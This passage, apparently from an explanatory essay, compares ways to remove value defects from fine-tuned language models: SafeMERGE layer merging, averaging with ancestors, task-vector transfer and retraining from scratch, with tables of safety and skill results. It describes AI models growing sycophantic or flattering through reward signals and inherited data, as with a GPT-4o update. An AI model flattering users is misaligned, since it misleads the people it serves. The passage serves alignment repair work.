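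As a routine habit, averaging with an ancestor can cost a lot of skill, as it did in Gilestro's six-generation population.

### Replacing only the damaged layers

*SafeMERGE* avoids some of that cost by merging only the layers in which fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned chat model's, layer by layer. The difference shows how alignment changed each layer.
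2. Measure how closely the fine-tuning changes in each layer match the directions of those alignment changes.
3. Flag every layer in which the match falls below a chosen threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale whose maximum is 1.
4. Average the flagged layers with the same layers of a separate safe model, and leave the others alone.

The next table shows the results for two models trained on school mathematics. The third row gives the results of merging the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model.

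| Model | Llama 3.1, mathematics score | Llama 3.1, harmful answers | Qwen 2.5, mathematics score | Qwen 2.5, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Whole-model merge | 77.1% | 13.5% | 65.7% | 17.7% |
| Selected layers merged | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |

Fine-tuning had raised Qwen's mathematics score by 22.4 points. Merging the whole model lost half of that gain, while merging only selected layers kept all of it and removed more of the harm.

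The results depended on which layers the researchers chose. When they selected layers by how far the weights had moved, instead of by direction, Llama's mathematics score fell to 42.1% and it still gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time. The layers that had changed most were evidently not the ones that had lost safety.

The researchers made the safe partner by training the chat model on up to 2,500 safety examples, so merging with it is not a pure reversion to a stored ancestor. This training probably explains how the merged models became safer than the original chat models, which going back to an old checkpoint can't achieve. The method also searches for changes related to alignment in general, but the researchers measured only harmful answers, so its effect on flattery or deception is unknown.

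### The wrong ancestor

A chat model's earliest ancestor is usually a pretrained model with no alignment training, and mixing even a little of it back in can make the chat model less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that a pretrained share of only 10% lowered the safety score on a toxicity test from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma 3 and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen 2.5. The pretrained models scored 43.2 and 60.3 respectively, so the Qwen mixture scored slightly lower than even its pretrained parent.

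At the same time, the Gemma mixture's accuracy on a difficult knowledge test rose from 39.8% to 41.4%, and the Qwen mixture's rose from 43.1% to 45.0%. Both were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A developer who tested only knowledge and calibration would have considered both merges a success.

The best checkpoint for a repair is therefore one saved after alignment but before the defect appeared. Trunk is that checkpoint for both medical models in the invented family. Root is older and has none of their defects, but it never learned to refuse anything.

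### Moving later skills onto a clean ancestor

If a defect and a skill entered the lineage in different generations, a developer can try to keep only the skill. Suppose that A is a clean ancestor, B is its defective child, and C is a child of B that has learned something useful. The developer takes the difference between C and B and adds it to A:

new model = A + (C − B)

Adding only a later generation's weight changes to the trunk skips the generation that introduced a defect, but it can't separate a skill from a defect that arrived in the same generation. In the medical lineage, Trunk + (Medic-2 − Medic-1) would avoid Medic-1's damage to refusals but bring in Medic-2's flattery along with its warmth.

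Developers have also used the same arithmetic to avoid repeating chat training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes ParamΔ, a method that adds the difference between a chat model and its pretrained parent to a newer version of that parent. The paper doesn't report how well such a transfer avoids carrying over value defects.

C learned its skill on top of B's weights, so the same changes may work differently on A. In the chains that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained, the effect of a fine-tune depended on which fine-tunes came before it.

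The developer can instead go back to A and repeat the later training. This takes more computing power but lets the skill adapt to A's weights. The developer must have kept the training data and settings as well as the checkpoint, and repeating the later training will recreate the defect if that training caused it.

### Retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch discards every inherited weight, including those behind defects that nobody has noticed. But the new model still has to learn from something, and a defect can return in several ways:

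- **Data.** The training text may include answers written by a defective model.
- **Teachers.** A developer may distil the old model, or a relative with the same defect, into the new one.
- **Graders.** An old model may score the new one's answers and reward its own faults.
- **Recipes.** The same reward signals and training settings may produce the same defect again.

If each of these four independently had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of bringing a defect back, the defect would return with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. Blocking two of them would lower this only to 36%.

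If OpenAI had trained a new model from scratch with the same mixture of reward signals it used for the GPT-4o update, that model would probably have been sycophantic too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models developed a harmless habit of often mentioning goblins and gremlins, which spread through both rewards and data. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and examples of it ended up in the fine-tuning data for a later model.

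OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise did not seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after the habit had grown stronger in GPT-5.4. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its programming tool, Codex.

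OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 inherited any weights from GPT-5.4, so it is unclear how much of the habit came through the data. The habit was also a quirk of style, and a value defect such as flattery could be harder to remove, because a filter can't find it by searching for a single word like "goblin".

Filtering may have to be very thorough. If 100,000 documents in the training data showed a bad habit and a filter removed 99% of them, 1,000 would remain. That is about four times as many as it took to teach a rare behaviour in the experiment that Gilestro cites. Nobody has shown that so few documents can also teach flattery or deception.

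Recent models depend heavily on earlier ones. Gilestro cites the alignment data that was more than 98% model-written, research showing that much of the public web is machine-translated, and a projection that developers will exhaust the stock of human text within a few years. OpenAI says it fine-tunes ChatGPT's models on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models". A model with entirely new weights can therefore still be trained on the output of many older models.

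Retraining from scratch should block some hidden traits, because subliminal learning works mainly between models that share their starting weights. It wouldn't block traits that are visible in the training data. To avoid those, the developer needs data from before the defect appeared, so an archive of human-written text is as useful as an archive of weights. Gilestro reports that the first study of model collapse, which did not test models' values, found only minor degradation when 10% of the original data was kept.

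### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it removes | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversion | every change since the checkpoint | all skills learned since then | defects older than the checkpoint |
| Averaging with an aligned ancestor | defects that fade when diluted | from almost no skill to half of what was gained | defects that survive dilution |
| Merging selected layers | damage in the flagged layers | almost no skill in tests, but needs a safe partner | damage in other layers |
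| Moving later skills onto an ancestor | defects from the skipped generations | skills may not transfer fully | defects learned along with the skill |
| Retraining from scratch | everything stored in the old weights | hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | defects in data, teachers, graders and recipes |

Full reversion has an advantage when a defect is serious and its cause is unknown. Further training can repair a defect only if someone knows what to correct, and a partial merge needs tests to show whether it has worked. Restoring an old checkpoint removes all later damage, including damage no one has identified. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o before investigating the cause. A developer who has the data and settings from each stage can then repeat the later training without the part that did the harm.
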